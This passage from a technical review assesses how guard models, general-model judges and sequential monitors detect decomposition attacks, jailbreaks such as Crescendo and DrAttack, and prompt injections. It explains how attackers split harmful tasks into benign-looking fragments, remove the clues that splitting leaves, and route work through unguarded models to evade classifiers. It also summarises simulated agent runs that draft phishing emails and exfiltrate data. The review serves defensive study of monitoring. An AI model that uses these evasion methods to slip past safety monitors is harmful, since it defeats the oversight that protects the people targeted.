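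Much of the larger encoder's improvement on these attacks comes from flagging more items rather than from recognizing the attacks better. It flagged 13.4% of all test items, compared with 4.8% for the smaller encoder, and its precision was 30%, compared with 52%. These figures imply a false-positive rate of about 10% for the larger encoder and about 2% for the smaller one. The larger encoder's overall AUC was also slightly lower, at 0.929 against 0.939. However, the split-question attack was harder than average for the smaller encoder and easier than average for the larger one, so there may be some real gain on that attack.

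The decoders in the comparison varied just as widely. Llama Guard 4, from 2025, missed 65.8% of harmful cases overall. A judge built on Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 0.6%, but it flagged a quarter of all inputs, and fewer than one in five of its flags were correct.

All these miss rates depend on doubtful labels. Jeon and colleagues state that the labels come from the two source benchmarks and apply to the original prompt, not the model's answer. But the published scores imply that only 4–5% of test items counted as harmful, which is hard to reconcile with benchmarks of mostly harmful prompts. In the training data, the seven judges also disagreed most about split-question attacks, where their agreement was barely above chance.

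In BSD's threat model, the provider never holds the combined answer, so these results apply only to attackers who have the guarded model combine the pieces.

### Where single-turn classifiers do well

Single-turn classifiers work much better on jailbreaks. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran ten jailbreak methods against seven language models and checked the prompts and answers with six filters. Nearly every method was detectable by at least one filter. They conclude that earlier work had overestimated how successful jailbreaks are in practice.

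The first two columns of the table show each filter's results on 417 plain harmful prompts and 417 benign prompts on the same topics. The last two show how often each filter missed an attack on GPT-4o in both the prompt and the answer. The attacks are Crescendo, which escalates gradually, and DrAttack, which splits a harmful request into pieces but puts them all in one prompt.

| Filter | Harmful prompts flagged | Benign prompts flagged | Crescendo missed | DrAttack missed |
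|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 4% | 17% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 1% | 3% |
| OpenAI moderation service | 77% | 5% | 23% | 50% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 3% | 90% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 48% | 46% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

PromptGuard catches every attack in the table because it flags everything, including all 417 benign prompts. Detection by "at least one filter" therefore means little if that filter is PromptGuard. The results for Llama Guard and o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, are more convincing because their false-positive rates are tolerable, at least for a research test. Most of the jailbreaks were designed to fool the main model, not a separate filter, so an attacker who took the filter into account might do better.

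DrAttack splits a harmful request into parts, much as a distributed attack does, but o3 missed only 3% of the attempts on GPT-4o because it could read all the parts together.

The benign prompts in this test were also easier to separate from the harmful ones than matched benign requests would be. For example, one pair contrasts a tutorial on the history of bomb technology with a tutorial on making a bomb. Both are about bombs, but the wording shows which request is harmful.

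### Do general models judge better than guard models?

Claude's refusals in BSD were more informative than Llama Guard's scores, which raises the question of whether providers should use a general model as the classifier. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) argued in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* that they should. Their benchmark, BELLS, contains 990 prompts at three levels of harmfulness and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions. They compared five specialised products with six general models from 2023 and 2024, each of which had to classify a prompt as harmful or benign.

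The general models performed best. GPT-4 detected about 87% of both plain harmful prompts and jailbreaks, with a false-positive rate of 1.5%. LLM Guard, a specialised product, detected 80% of jailbreaks but only 0.2% of harmful questions asked plainly. (The paper's summary table appears to have these two columns swapped, since its breakdown by type of harm shows LLM Guard missing nearly every plain question.) Mariaccia and colleagues infer that such products detect the form of known jailbreaks rather than harmful meaning. A fragment doesn't need a jailbreak, so such a product would have nothing to detect in it.

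On plain questions, Llama Guard 4 averaged about 63% across eleven types of harm, better than most of the specialised products. GPT-4 averaged about 85% on the same measure.

BELLS also found that general models often answer questions that they themselves classify as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this up to 30% of the time and Mistral Large more than half the time. If models also do this with fragments, their refusal rates underestimate how many fragments they would classify as harmful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42% of BSD fragments, but it might have classified some of those as harmful if asked.

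Guard models did better on a newer version of the benchmark. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems and found no significant difference between the best guard models and the best general models on ordinary harmful prompts. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B in strict mode detected 94.9% of these prompts and flagged no benign ones. The general model gpt-oss-120b detected 93.5%, with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, but took nearly four times as long.

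General models still outperformed specialised systems on jailbreaks, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. When a benign request was phrased like a jailbreak, the median specialised system flagged it 50.4% of the time and the median general model 14.2%. Within a family of general models, newer or larger models mostly raised fewer false alarms without detecting more attacks. Between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, for instance, the false-positive rate fell from 25.6% to 14.4%, while the detection rate for jailbreaks rose only from 76.6% to 77.7%.

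This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a general model on live traffic, but it is weak evidence about fragments. Waibl and colleagues excluded borderline prompts, which fragments often resemble, from their test of ordinary harmful content, and they included no multi-turn attacks.

### Newer guard models on fragments

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested current guard models on this harder material in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. Their benchmark, DecompBench, splits 253 harmful tasks for AI agents, such as stealing data or tampering with audit records, into about 1,500 fragments. They showed each fragment by itself to three guard models that they hadn't used to build the benchmark. Llama Guard 4 12B labelled 97.3% of the fragments benign, Granite Guardian 4.1 8B 97.0%, and Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B 96.5%. The kind of selection used in *FragBench* therefore can't explain these results.

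Qwen3Guard flagged 94.9% of the plainly harmful prompts in BELLS-O but only 3.5% of the fragments in DecompBench. Even if it flagged no benign requests, its verdicts on the fragments would have an AUC of about 0.52. Similarly, in *AgentHazard* (2026), another agent benchmark, no guard model flagged more than 5% of tasks from their first step alone.

Kothamasu and colleagues take the high pass rates as evidence that their fragments are benign in isolation. The rates would also be high if the fragments contained warning signs that guard models miss, as Llama Guard seems to have done with the BSD fragments. The benign reading is more plausible here because many of the fragments are instructions to query a database, edit a file or send a message. Office workers routinely give agents such instructions, and guard models are trained mainly on conversations about harmful subjects. A general model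 might still notice more, as Claude and GPT-5 did in BSD, although the Claude judges did not always flag more of *FragBench*'s original fragments than Llama Guard 4 did.

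## Why does a better per-prompt classifier close only part of the gap?

Qwen3Guard flagged only 3.5% of DecompBench's fragments, which could have three causes. The fragments may contain nothing that distinguishes them from honest requests. They may contain clues that the classifier never learned to use. Or the classifier may give them fairly high scores that still fall below the threshold, because the operator set it high enough to avoid flagging honest users.

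Suppose that 40 of 100 fragments contain a clue that never appears in an honest request, and the other 60 are word for word what honest users ask. The classifier detects the clue in 25 fragments, and 15 of those score above the threshold, so its recall is 15%. Of the 85 fragments it misses, 10 contain a detected clue but score below the threshold, 15 contain a clue it wasn't trained well enough to detect, and 60 contain no clue. Better training and a looser threshold could raise recall to 40%. Raising it further would require the classifier to flag honest requests at the same rate as the fragments identical to them.

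In a real test, nobody knows in advance how many fragments contain a clue. But we can calculate a minimum for how much the two groups of prompts differ from a single classifier's AUC. A few experiments have also changed the training or the fragments while keeping the monitor's scope the same.

### Two requests that are harmful only together

Suppose a harmful task requires two pieces of information, A and B. Each of 100 attackers asks once for A and once for B. Of 100 honest users, 50 need only A and 50 need only B, and each asks twice, perhaps because the first answer was unclear.

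| Group | Requests for A | Requests for B | Users who ask for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 attackers | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 honest users | 100 | 100 | 0 |

A single-turn classifier can only detect whether a prompt asks for A or for B. If it flags A, it catches half of the attackers' prompts and flags half of the honest ones. Its AUC is the chance that a random attacker's prompt scores higher than a random honest one, with ties counting as half. Half the time, the two prompts ask for the same thing and tie. The rest of the time, one asks for A and the other for B, and the attacker's prompt is equally likely to be either. So the AUC is 0.5 whatever scores the classifier gives, and a larger model or more training data can't change that. A monitor that reads both of a user's requests can separate the groups perfectly by flagging everyone who asks for both A and B.

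In practice, some honest users also ask for both. If five of the 100 did, the wider monitor would have a false-positive rate of 5%. Reading more context helps only to the extent that honest users rarely make the same combination of requests.

The example depends on how common the requests are, not just on whether they are harmless. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (Hu and Wang, 2026) separates these two properties in a study of harmful programs that an attacker splits across the messages of several cooperating AI agents. An attack is "locally benign" if every piece is harmless but the assembled program is not. It is "locally indistinguishable" if the pieces also look statistically like ordinary traffic. Only local indistinguishability defeats a detector. A classifier can still use a harmless question about an obscure industrial valve as evidence if hardly any honest users ask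 it.

The result also depends on which benign requests are in the comparison. Suppose 1% of benign requests are for A or B. A classifier that flags every request for A or B would catch every fragment with a false-positive rate of 1%, and its AUC against general benign traffic would be 0.995. Against matched benign requests, its AUC would still be 0.5, because it would also flag every honest user who wanted A or B.

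### A limit on AUC

In practice, the distributions of fragments and benign requests partly overlap. The usual measure of their difference is the total variation distance, *t*, which is the largest gap, over all sets of prompts, between the share of fragments in the set and the share of benign requests in it. If 30% of fragments and 20% of benign requests mention a spreadsheet, for instance, *t* is at least 0.10. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) also gives an equivalent definition, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all possible prompts. A value of 0 means the two groups have the same distribution, and 1 means they have no prompts in common.

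No single-turn classifier, however it works, can exceed this limit:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + *t* − *t*²/2

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved it for detectors of machine-written text and pointed out that it holds for any two distributions. Hu and Wang apply it to fragments. The proof is short:

1. At any threshold, the prompts that a classifier flags form a set. Recall is the share of fragments in that set, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign requests in it. By the definition of *t*, recall can exceed the false-positive rate by at most *t*.
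2. Recall also can't exceed 1. On a plot of recall against the false-positive rate, the best conceivable curve therefore starts at height *t*, rises at 45 degrees until it reaches 1, and stays there.
3. The area above this curve is a right triangle with two sides of length 1 − *t*, so its area is (1 − *t*)²/2. Subtracting that from 1 gives the limit.

With *t* = 0.1, the AUC can be at most 0.595. Conversely, an observed AUC implies that *t* is at least 1 − √(2 × (1 − AUC)). Llama Guard reached an AUC of 0.76 on BSD's fragments after training, so *t* must be at least about 0.31, which means those fragments did carry a signal. Brown and colleagues cite "the impossibility of misuse detection at the level of individual prompts" as a reason to monitor a user's history, but that phrase is too strong for their own data.

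A low AUC is harder to interpret, because the classifier may have missed the signal. In one of Hu and Wang's tests, a statistical monitor that read one fragment at a time had an AUC of about 0.48. Hu and Wang had deliberately put a piece of code in each fragment, and a simple check for program code, applied to the same single fragments, had an AUC of 1.00. If they had reported only the statistical monitor's score, a reader could have concluded that the fragments contained nothing to detect.

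Two cases with the same *t* can also differ in whether the best classifier is usable. Suppose *t* = 0.1 because a tenth of the fragments contain an unmistakable clue, a tenth of the benign requests are unmistakably honest, and the rest cannot be told apart. The best classifier then reaches the AUC limit of 0.595 and catches 10% of fragments without any false alarms, so an operator could use it. Now suppose *t* = 0.1 because every prompt is one of two kinds, and the first kind makes up 55% of fragments and 45% of benign requests. The best AUC is then 0.55, and the best recall at a 1% false-positive rate is about 1.2%, which is too low for an operator to use.

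The second case also contradicts the claim in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) that the best possible detector always reaches the AUC limit. That detector always achieves the largest possible gap between recall and false positives at some threshold, but not necessarily at every threshold. Sadasivan and colleagues claim only that any distribution can be paired with another for which a detector reaches the limit. Chakraborty and colleagues are right, however, that the limit rises when a detector can combine many samples from the same source, which is the basis for monitoring a user's history.

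### Clues that training can recover

Training alone improved Llama Guard's performance on BSD's fragments, but how much of that improvement would hold against a new attacker depends on which clues the classifier learned to use.

The distance *t* reflects every statistical difference between the two groups, including those unrelated to harm. Hu and Wang show this on R-Judge, a collection of records of AI agents at work. A classifier given only the length of each record had an AUC of 0.94. By the formula, length alone makes *t* at least 0.65. When Hu and Wang made the attacks the same length as the benign records, the classifier's AUC fell to chance.

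In their main experiment, they kept the assembled program the same and varied how much of it was visible in each fragment. A monitor that read single fragments had an AUC between 0.86 and 1.00 when the fragments contained conspicuous text, and 0.60 when each fragment read like an ordinary sentence. They found the same pattern with a neural network that others had trained to detect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in the material an AI agent reads. That detector's AUC was 0.82 to 0.84 on attacks that were only split up, and about 0.50 once each fragment also looked like ordinary output.

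So to defeat a single-turn classifier, an attacker who splits a task also has to remove the clues that splitting leaves behind. This probably explains part of the variation between benchmarks.

The neural detector's recall on the ordinary-looking fragments stayed at zero when Hu and Wang raised the permitted false-positive rate from 1% to 5% and then 10%, so the threshold did not cause the failure. Joining the fragments into one text didn't help either. A check on whether the fragments could be grouped and ordered into a single object had an AUC of 1.00, so the monitor needed to look for the right relationship between fragments as well as read more text.

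These experiments used three fragments per attack, all within one task, and the harmful output was always a program. Requests in plain language may contain different clues. The fragments were also designed to look ordinary, and one detector's failure on them doesn't prove that every detector would fail.

### Harm without a harmful answer

Retraining also requires deciding which fragments to label unsafe. Guard models learn from labels based only on the content of each exchange, and many fragments are safe by that standard. Two lines of work argue that this standard misses part of what a model contributes to harm.

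*Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of adversary. A "security adversary", such as someone using a jailbreak, tries to make the model produce a forbidden output, and either succeeds or fails. An "inferential adversary" tries to learn something forbidden from outputs that may all be acceptable. This second kind can succeed to varying degrees, so the paper measures success by how much the adversary's beliefs change.

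Take a forbidden question with a known correct answer. Let *p*₀ be the adversary's confidence in that answer before using the model, and *p*₁ the confidence afterwards. The "impermissible information leakage" is:

leakage = *p*₁ × log(*p*₁ / *p*₀)

The logarithm measures the proportional increase in confidence. Multiplying by *p*₁ gives more weight to increases that leave the adversary nearly certain. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but the first counts a hundred times as much. Becoming confident in a wrong answer doesn't count as leakage.

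Suppose an adversary starts with four equally likely options, and three harmless answers raise its confidence in the correct one from 25% to 40%, then 60%, then 90%. With natural logarithms, the total leakage after each answer is 0.19, 0.53 and 1.15. None of the answers needs to state the correct option, so a classifier looking for forbidden content could correctly pass them all.

Glukhov and colleagues then ask what a filter would have to guarantee. If a filter limits the expected leakage to ε per answer and can't see earlier conversations, the limit for *k* answers is *kε* plus a term for answers that reveal more together than separately. Even if that extra term is zero, a limit of 0.05 per answer allows a total of 1.0 over twenty answers, close to the 1.15 in the example. If the pieces are like A and B, the extra term could matter more than *kε*.

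Glukhov and colleagues compare this to the history of data privacy and want AI safety to change in a similar way. Organisations once published datasets with the names removed, assuming nobody could identify the people in them. Researchers identified people anyway by combining the remaining details. Privacy researchers responded with methods that limit how much any release can reveal about a person.

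The leakage measure is hard to apply outside a test because the provider would need a list of forbidden questions and a good idea of what attackers already believe. It also counts facts that the adversary could have found in a textbook, so it can overstate how much the model contributed.

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) makes the other argument. It considers an adversary with access to several models. At each step the adversary chooses a model, sends it a prompt and reads the output, and wins by obtaining an output with some malicious property. Many harmful tasks combine difficult but innocent work with easy but openly malicious work. As in BSD, the adversary uses a strong, guarded model and a weak, unguarded one, giving the difficult part to the strong model and the malicious part to the weak one.

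A model can therefore enable misuse without ever producing a harmful output. Jones and colleagues stress that this holds even for a model that nobody could jailbreak, because the adversary uses it exactly as its developer intended. A classifier that labelled the content of every exchange correctly would allow all of the strong model's work. The argument applies only to adversaries who cannot do the difficult part unaided, because anyone who could would gain nothing from the strong model.

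This arrangement is also a problem for monitors that read more context. In the A-and-B example, the attackers could get B from a model on their own computers and ask the provider only for A. Their histories would then look just like those of honest users who want A, so no monitor at the provider could tell the two groups apart by their requests. More context helps only when enough of the attack passes through the provider's service.

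### What a strict threshold costs honest users

A provider can always catch more fragments by lowering the threshold, but it may then flag more benign requests too. Recall can't exceed the false-positive rate by more than *t*, so a classifier that catches 80% of fragments must flag at least 80% − *t* of benign requests. The table shows this minimum for several values of *t*, though a real classifier could do much worse.

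| *t* | Highest possible AUC | Highest recall at a 1% false-positive rate | Lowest false-positive rate at 80% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1% | 80% |
| 0.10 | 0.595 | 11% | 70% |
| 0.31 | 0.76 | 32% | 49% |
| 0.60 | 0.92 | 61% | 20% |
| 0.89 | 0.99 | 90% | 0% |

The last row matches an example from Sadasivan and colleagues, in which a recall of 90% with a false-positive rate of 1% requires a *t* of at least 0.89. Two groups of prompts that differ this much overlap very little, which is unlikely for ordinary-looking fragments and the honest requests that match them.

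Recall also depends on the benign requests used to set the threshold. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) sets thresholds that block at most 1% of matched honest requests and at most 0.5% of ordinary traffic from WildChat. A limit on ordinary traffic alone would protect people with unusual but honest needs much less. If requests for A made up 0.1% of traffic, a classifier could refuse all of them and still meet the 0.5% limit. The limit on matched requests prevents this, but it also caps recall at 1% when fragments and matched requests have the same distribution.

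If one in 10,000 requests for A comes from an attacker, refusing all of them turns away 9,999 honest users for every fragment stopped. This is worth doing only if stopping one fragment prevents more harm than those 9,999 refusals cause. A provider might reasonably refuse every request for a critical step in making a biological weapon, but not every request for a command that renames files.

Glukhov and colleagues prove a more general version of this trade-off. A filter that limits leakage also limits what an honest user can learn, and the limit is tightest for users whose questions overlap most with the forbidden ones. A researcher who needs exactly the fact that an attacker needs can learn little more than the attacker is allowed to. In a practical example from Jones and colleagues, a model that is good only at explanatory tasks, such as summarising server logs, could help an attacker by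 simplifying complicated material for a weaker model. The same explanations help developers fix bugs and spot intrusions.

### Fragments that are rare or dangerous alone

A per-prompt classifier can still stop some distributed attacks, because blocking one piece may be enough when the attacker needs them all. In the A-and-B example, refusing A stops all 100 attackers from getting both pieces, and half of the honest users are unaffected.

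The defender does even better if one necessary fragment is easy to recognise. Suppose one of an attack's seven fragments is something no honest user asks for, and the other six are indistinguishable from honest requests. A classifier that flags only the unusual fragment has a recall of 14% and an AUC of 0.57, close to chance. It still interrupts every attack and never refuses an honest user, which a benchmark that reports only the average over fragments would not show.

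Hu and Wang show when this can work. If a system raises an alarm whenever it flags any fragment of an attack, its detection rate can't exceed the sum of the fragments' false-positive rates plus the sum of their *t* values. A single fragment with a *t* of 1 is enough to allow perfect detection. If every *t* is zero, seven fragments at a false-positive rate of 0.1% each give a detection rate of at most 0.7%, and loosening the threshold mostly creates false alarms.

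Blocking a necessary fragment stops the attack only if the attacker can't reword the request or get the answer elsewhere. An attacker with a capable open model, a search engine or a good library may have several ways to find a single missing answer. The best fragments to block are therefore those that require the guarded model's abilities, but these may also be valuable to honest experts.

Other fragments are dangerous enough to refuse no matter who asks, and many of BSD's seem to be of this kind. A provider that refuses them is applying a rule about what the model may disclose, so it doesn't need to tell attackers from honest users. The AUC against matched benign requests is then irrelevant, because the provider refuses those too.

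### When judging single prompts fails and when it works

Even a well-trained single-turn classifier will fail to stop a distributed attack when all of these conditions hold:

- The fragments appear in about the same proportions among honest requests that the provider wants to answer.
- No fragment is both necessary to the attack and easy to recognise.
- The attacker combines the answers, and does any openly harmful work, where the classifier can't see it.

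It can succeed, given suitable training and a suitable threshold, when at least one of these holds:

- A single exchange contains the whole harmful request or a harmful answer, as in most jailbreaks.
- A necessary fragment is rare among honest users, and the attacker can neither disguise it nor get the answer elsewhere.
- The attacker's method leaves recognisable traces in enough of the fragments, and the attacker doesn't know about them or can't remove them.
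- A necessary fragment asks for something so dangerous that the provider is willing to refuse it to everyone, including people with a good reason to ask.

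## How much does reading the whole conversation recover?

The simplest way to give a classifier more context is to show it more of the attack. *AgentHazard* did this with existing guard models. It contains 2,653 tasks for AI agents that control a computer. Each task pairs a harmful objective, such as copying private data out of a company's systems, with steps that resemble routine debugging or maintenance. The researchers gave each guard model a task's first step, then its first two steps, and so on up to the full list.

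### Adding steps one at a time

The table shows the share of tasks that each guard model flagged. The numbers after "Qwen3Guard" give the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Guard model | First step | First two | First three | First four (longer tasks only) | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 4.1% | 11.6% | 22.0% | 35.0% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 2.3% | 5.3% | 11.5% | 22.9% | 16.6% |
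| Qwen3Guard 4B | 1.4% | 3.6% | 9.5% | 21.4% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.9% | 3.5% | 10.3% | 22.2% | 16.2% |

The four-step column, where detection seems to peak before falling, isn't directly comparable with the others because it covers only the 1,296 tasks that have at least four steps, while they cover all 2,653. The remaining 1,357 tasks are complete by the third step, so their detection rate can't rise any further.

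We can estimate Qwen3Guard 8B's flag rates for longer and shorter tasks separately if we assume that it flags longer tasks as often from their first four steps as from all their steps. After three steps, it flags about 10% of tasks in each group. A fourth step raises the rate to 22% for longer tasks, while the rate for shorter tasks stays at 10%, so the average over all tasks is 16%. This suggests that adding more text probably kept helping as long as there was more to add.

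The 8B version of Qwen3Guard has about thirteen times as many parameters as the 0.6B version, but their detection rates on complete tasks are almost the same. *AgentHazard* infers that detection is limited by the training data rather than the model's capacity. This is plausible for steps that mention scripts and configuration files, but the researchers did not retrain any of the models, and the three Qwen3Guard versions could share some other weakness.

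The guard-model test includes no honest tasks, so it can't measure a false-positive rate. That rate matters more for longer inputs, because they contain more words that could trigger a flag whether or not the steps add up to anything harmful. If Llama Guard flagged 2% of honest lists of the same length, its verdicts on complete tasks would have an AUC of about 0.63, which is weak but useful. If it flagged 25%, the AUC would be 0.51, and the rise in its flag rate from 4% to 27% would mostly reflect length.

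The guard models also read only the instructions, not what an agent did with them. In a separate test, the researchers ran the tasks on real agents in a sandbox and had Gemini 3 Flash judge the results. When the agents used the model Qwen2.5-Coder, the judge found harmful behaviour after the first step in 23% to 34% of tasks, depending on the software that ran the agent. The researchers gave the judge the harmful objective, which a real monitor wouldn't have, so its results aren't directly comparable with the guard models' 4% or less. But they suggest that an agent's actions can reveal harm before the user's instructions do.

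### A monitor that rereads the conversation at each request

Guard models look for content in forbidden categories. In *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2025) instead prompted general models to look for a harmful purpose behind a series of requests. As Pramod and colleagues describe it, the monitor reads all the user's prompts so far, estimates the probability of harmful intent, and stops the conversation when the estimate crosses a threshold. In the surprise-party example, it would first judge the request for songs, then the songs and the cake recipe together, and so on.

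Chen and colleagues compared ten models as the monitor on their own dataset, DecomposedHarm. Each harmful task in the dataset is split into seemingly benign requests, and people checked the splits. A small model did better than reasoning models at a fraction of the cost when it was given worked examples or asked to reason step by step.

They counted a flag as correct if it came at or before the request that made the harmful goal achievable, so even a flag on the first request earned full credit. They set no limit on false alarms and reported F1 and the share of attacks stopped.

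Pramod and colleagues reran nine versions of the monitor's prompt with a limit on false positives. They used Gemma 4, an open model from Google, and gave it the agent's tool outputs as well as the user's prompts. Five versions had AUCs of 0.94 to 0.96 and caught 93% to 95% of attacks while flagging at most 10% of honest conversations. The other four, which all included worked examples, gave the highest possible score to between 10% and 31% of honest conversations, so no threshold could bring their false-positive rate down to 10%.

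Worked examples were among the features that helped in the original test. The two tests used different models and inputs, so their results don't contradict each other. With Qwen3.6, another open model, only two of the four versions had this problem. An operator would still need to check any such prompt against honest conversations from its own service.

Rereading the whole conversation after every message takes much more compute than reading each message once. In a conversation of 30 messages of equal length, a monitor that rereads everything processes 465 messages' worth of text instead of 30. Using a small model can offset much of the extra compute. As a sequential monitor, Qwen3.5 with 2 billion parameters had an AUC of 0.94, only slightly below the 0.96 of the 27-billion-parameter version.

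In the same tests, extra reasoning was not worth the money. Asking Gemma 4 to reason step by step made its output 49 to 80 times as long and raised its AUC by only 0.01 to 0.04. Qwen3.6's output became 38 to 113 times as long, and its AUC fell slightly for every type of prompt.

### What interleaved honest requests do

Chen and colleagues found that attacks were harder to recognise when harmless requests were mixed into the conversation. Pramod and colleagues repeated the test by inserting a harmless request into each gap between harmful ones with a probability of one half. This added three harmless requests on average to an attack with seven fragments, the median number. With Gemma 4, every monitor's recall fell, but only by 1 to 5 percentage points, and AUC changed by no more than 0.012.

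This is encouraging, but the test was mild because most requests in each conversation still belonged to the attack. It may also understate how much the added requests hurt detection. They lengthened the attacks to 42 messages on average, while the honest conversations stayed at 28. A conversation's score is the highest score of any message in it, so the longer attacks had more chances to cross the threshold. Adding the same number of requests to the honest conversations would have made the comparison fairer.

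### Judging what the agent does

The benchmark from Pramod and colleagues contains about 6,200 conversations between a user, an AI agent and the agent's tools. For distributed attacks, they took 582 harmful and 583 honest series of requests from DecomposedHarm. Gemma 4 wrote the agent's replies and simulated the tools' outputs. The benchmark also includes the 582 diluted attacks, 1,644 conversations in which the agent refuses partway through, and 2,828 conversations that involve prompt injection.

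Pramod and colleagues compared 17 monitor configurations. The table shows how four of them, all using Gemma 4, performed on the distributed attacks, including the diluted ones. Recall is the highest each monitor reached while flagging at most 10% of honest conversations.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message only, judging the action in it | 0.90 | 78% |
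| The whole conversation, judging its overall purpose | 0.96 | 96% |
| The whole conversation, judging the agent's latest action | 0.95 | 94% |
| Quotes that another call to the model selected from the conversation | 0.95 | 93% |

Comparing the first two rows gives a good estimate of how much reading the conversation adds, although the monitors also differ in what they judge. Recall rises from 78% to 96%. Across nine models, AUC rose by 0.03 to 0.09.

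The monitor that reads one message at a time still does far better than guard models do on single fragments. It reads the agent's messages instead of the user's, and an agent that helps with an attack eventually has to do something harmful, such as logging in with a stolen password. It also has many chances to catch the attack, because a single flagged message flags the whole conversation. In an ordinary chat, where the attacker uses the answers elsewhere, the provider might never see a harmful action.

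Guard models did well on these conversations too. Given the running transcript, Llama Guard 4 had an AUC of 0.91 and Qwen3Guard 8B had 0.90. They caught 83% and 69% of the undiluted attacks, respectively, at a false positive rate of at most 10%. Yet Qwen3Guard 8B flagged only 16% of complete tasks in *AgentHazard*.

Several differences could explain this. Pramod and colleagues used the probability that the guard model assigned to "unsafe" and chose a threshold that allowed 10% false positives, whereas *AgentHazard* used the model's ordinary verdict. Pramod and colleagues' transcripts also included the agent's actions, and their attacks may have been less well disguised. No experiment separates these causes, but a provider can easily check the effect of the threshold by saving the guard model's probabilities and measuring how many more attacks a lower threshold would catch and how many more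 honest users it would flag.

A monitor that judges the agent's latest action also works on more kinds of attack than one that judges the conversation's overall purpose. On prompt injections, the action monitor had an AUC of 0.985, while the purpose monitor had only 0.52. Every conversation in that test contained the malicious instruction, including those in which the agent ignored it, so the purpose monitor couldn't use the instruction's presence to tell the conversations apart. On distributed attacks, the action monitor's AUC was 0.01 lower than the purpose monitor's.

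The exchange classifier that Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic also evaluates new text in context, since an answer such as "use the second one, but double the amount" means little without the question. But including the question doesn't necessarily help detect a distributed attack in which every question and answer is acceptable on its own.

### When the flag comes

A flag is of limited use if it comes after an agent has sent stolen data to an attacker, so Pramod and colleagues also recorded when each monitor first raised one. They define a "harm window" that opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when it makes the tool call that achieves the attacker's final goal. The median window in distributed attacks is 10 messages long.

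In one of the conversations, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and at message 25 commits to sending it. It then collects passwords from the replies and uses them to log in. At message 68, it sends confidential financial data to the attacker. The harm window runs from message 25 to 68, so a first flag at message 14 counts as too early and one at message 71 as too late.

The next table shows when four monitors first flagged the attacks. Pramod and colleagues set the monitors' thresholds in advance on a separate sample of honest conversations, aiming for a 10% false-positive rate.

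| Monitor | Too early | In the window | Too late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message only | 43.5% | 33.4% | 1.4% | 21.6% |
| Whole conversation, overall purpose | 88.8% | 3.8% | 1.1% | 6.3% |
| Whole conversation, latest action | 74.0% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Selected quotes | 52.0% | 37.8% | 1.9% | 8.3% |

The headline results are better, ranging from 17% in the window for the overall-purpose monitor to 50% for the monitor that reads selected quotes. To get them, Pramod and colleagues chose each monitor's best threshold after seeing the test results, which a provider couldn't do with live traffic.

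The problem is almost entirely early flags, some of which are a side effect of how the monitors work. The overall-purpose monitor scores the user's messages as well as the agent's, so it often flags a harmful request one message before the agent acts on it. When Pramod and colleagues counted only its scores on the agent's messages, its best result rose from 17% to 41%.

Of 21 early flags examined in detail, 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or searching for someone's login details. Two were on actions that were already harmful, so the label marking the start of the window was a few steps late. Only one was on a conversation that had contained nothing harmful up to that point.

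So "too early" usually means that the monitor flagged the attack while the agent was still preparing it. A provider trying to prevent harm might want that. Early flags become a problem if honest users often do the same preparation, for example when a security team drafts a fake phishing email for training. They are also a problem if interrupting an agent's legitimate work does significant harm.

The start of the window is also uncertain. Claude Opus 5 chose the starting message in each conversation, and it found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 attacks. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled 40 of the conversations and chose the same message in 27.

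### What counts as a false alarm when the agent refuses?

Pramod and colleagues tested whether monitors respond to actions or only to harmful-sounding requests. They cut attacks off just before the agent's first harmful commitment and added a refusal. With most models, monitors that judge actions flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations. The monitor that judges overall purpose flagged 82% to 99%, excluding one model with an unusually strict threshold. This monitor typically gave the refusal itself a suspicion score of 8 or 9 out of 10, apparently because refusing to help with fraud confirms that the user asked for it.

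Pramod and colleagues count all these flags as false positives because the agent causes no harm. That makes sense if a flag interrupts the agent, since there is no harmful action to stop. But the user is still attempting an attack, so flagging the refusal is correct if a flag sends the account for review. The monitor's accuracy therefore depends on what its flags are used for.

### Ten percent is a generous limit

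A false-positive rate of 10% is too high for most services, because misuse is rare. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, only about one flag in a thousand would be correct, even for a monitor that catches 95% of attacks.

Pramod and colleagues tested the benchmark's three main monitors with Gemma 4 on both kinds of attack, and in five of the six cases no threshold kept false positives within a 2% limit. Each monitor scores conversations from 1 to 10, and too many honest conversations scored 10, so no threshold could separate them from attacks with the same score. A finer scale might fix this, but only if the model can distinguish honest conversations from attacks.

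Claude Haiku 4.5 was more cautious. At its strictest setting, it caught 55% of distributed attacks and flagged no honest conversations. That is promising, but the sample had fewer than 150 honest conversations. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of honest conversations on average would still flag none in a sample of that size about a quarter of the time.

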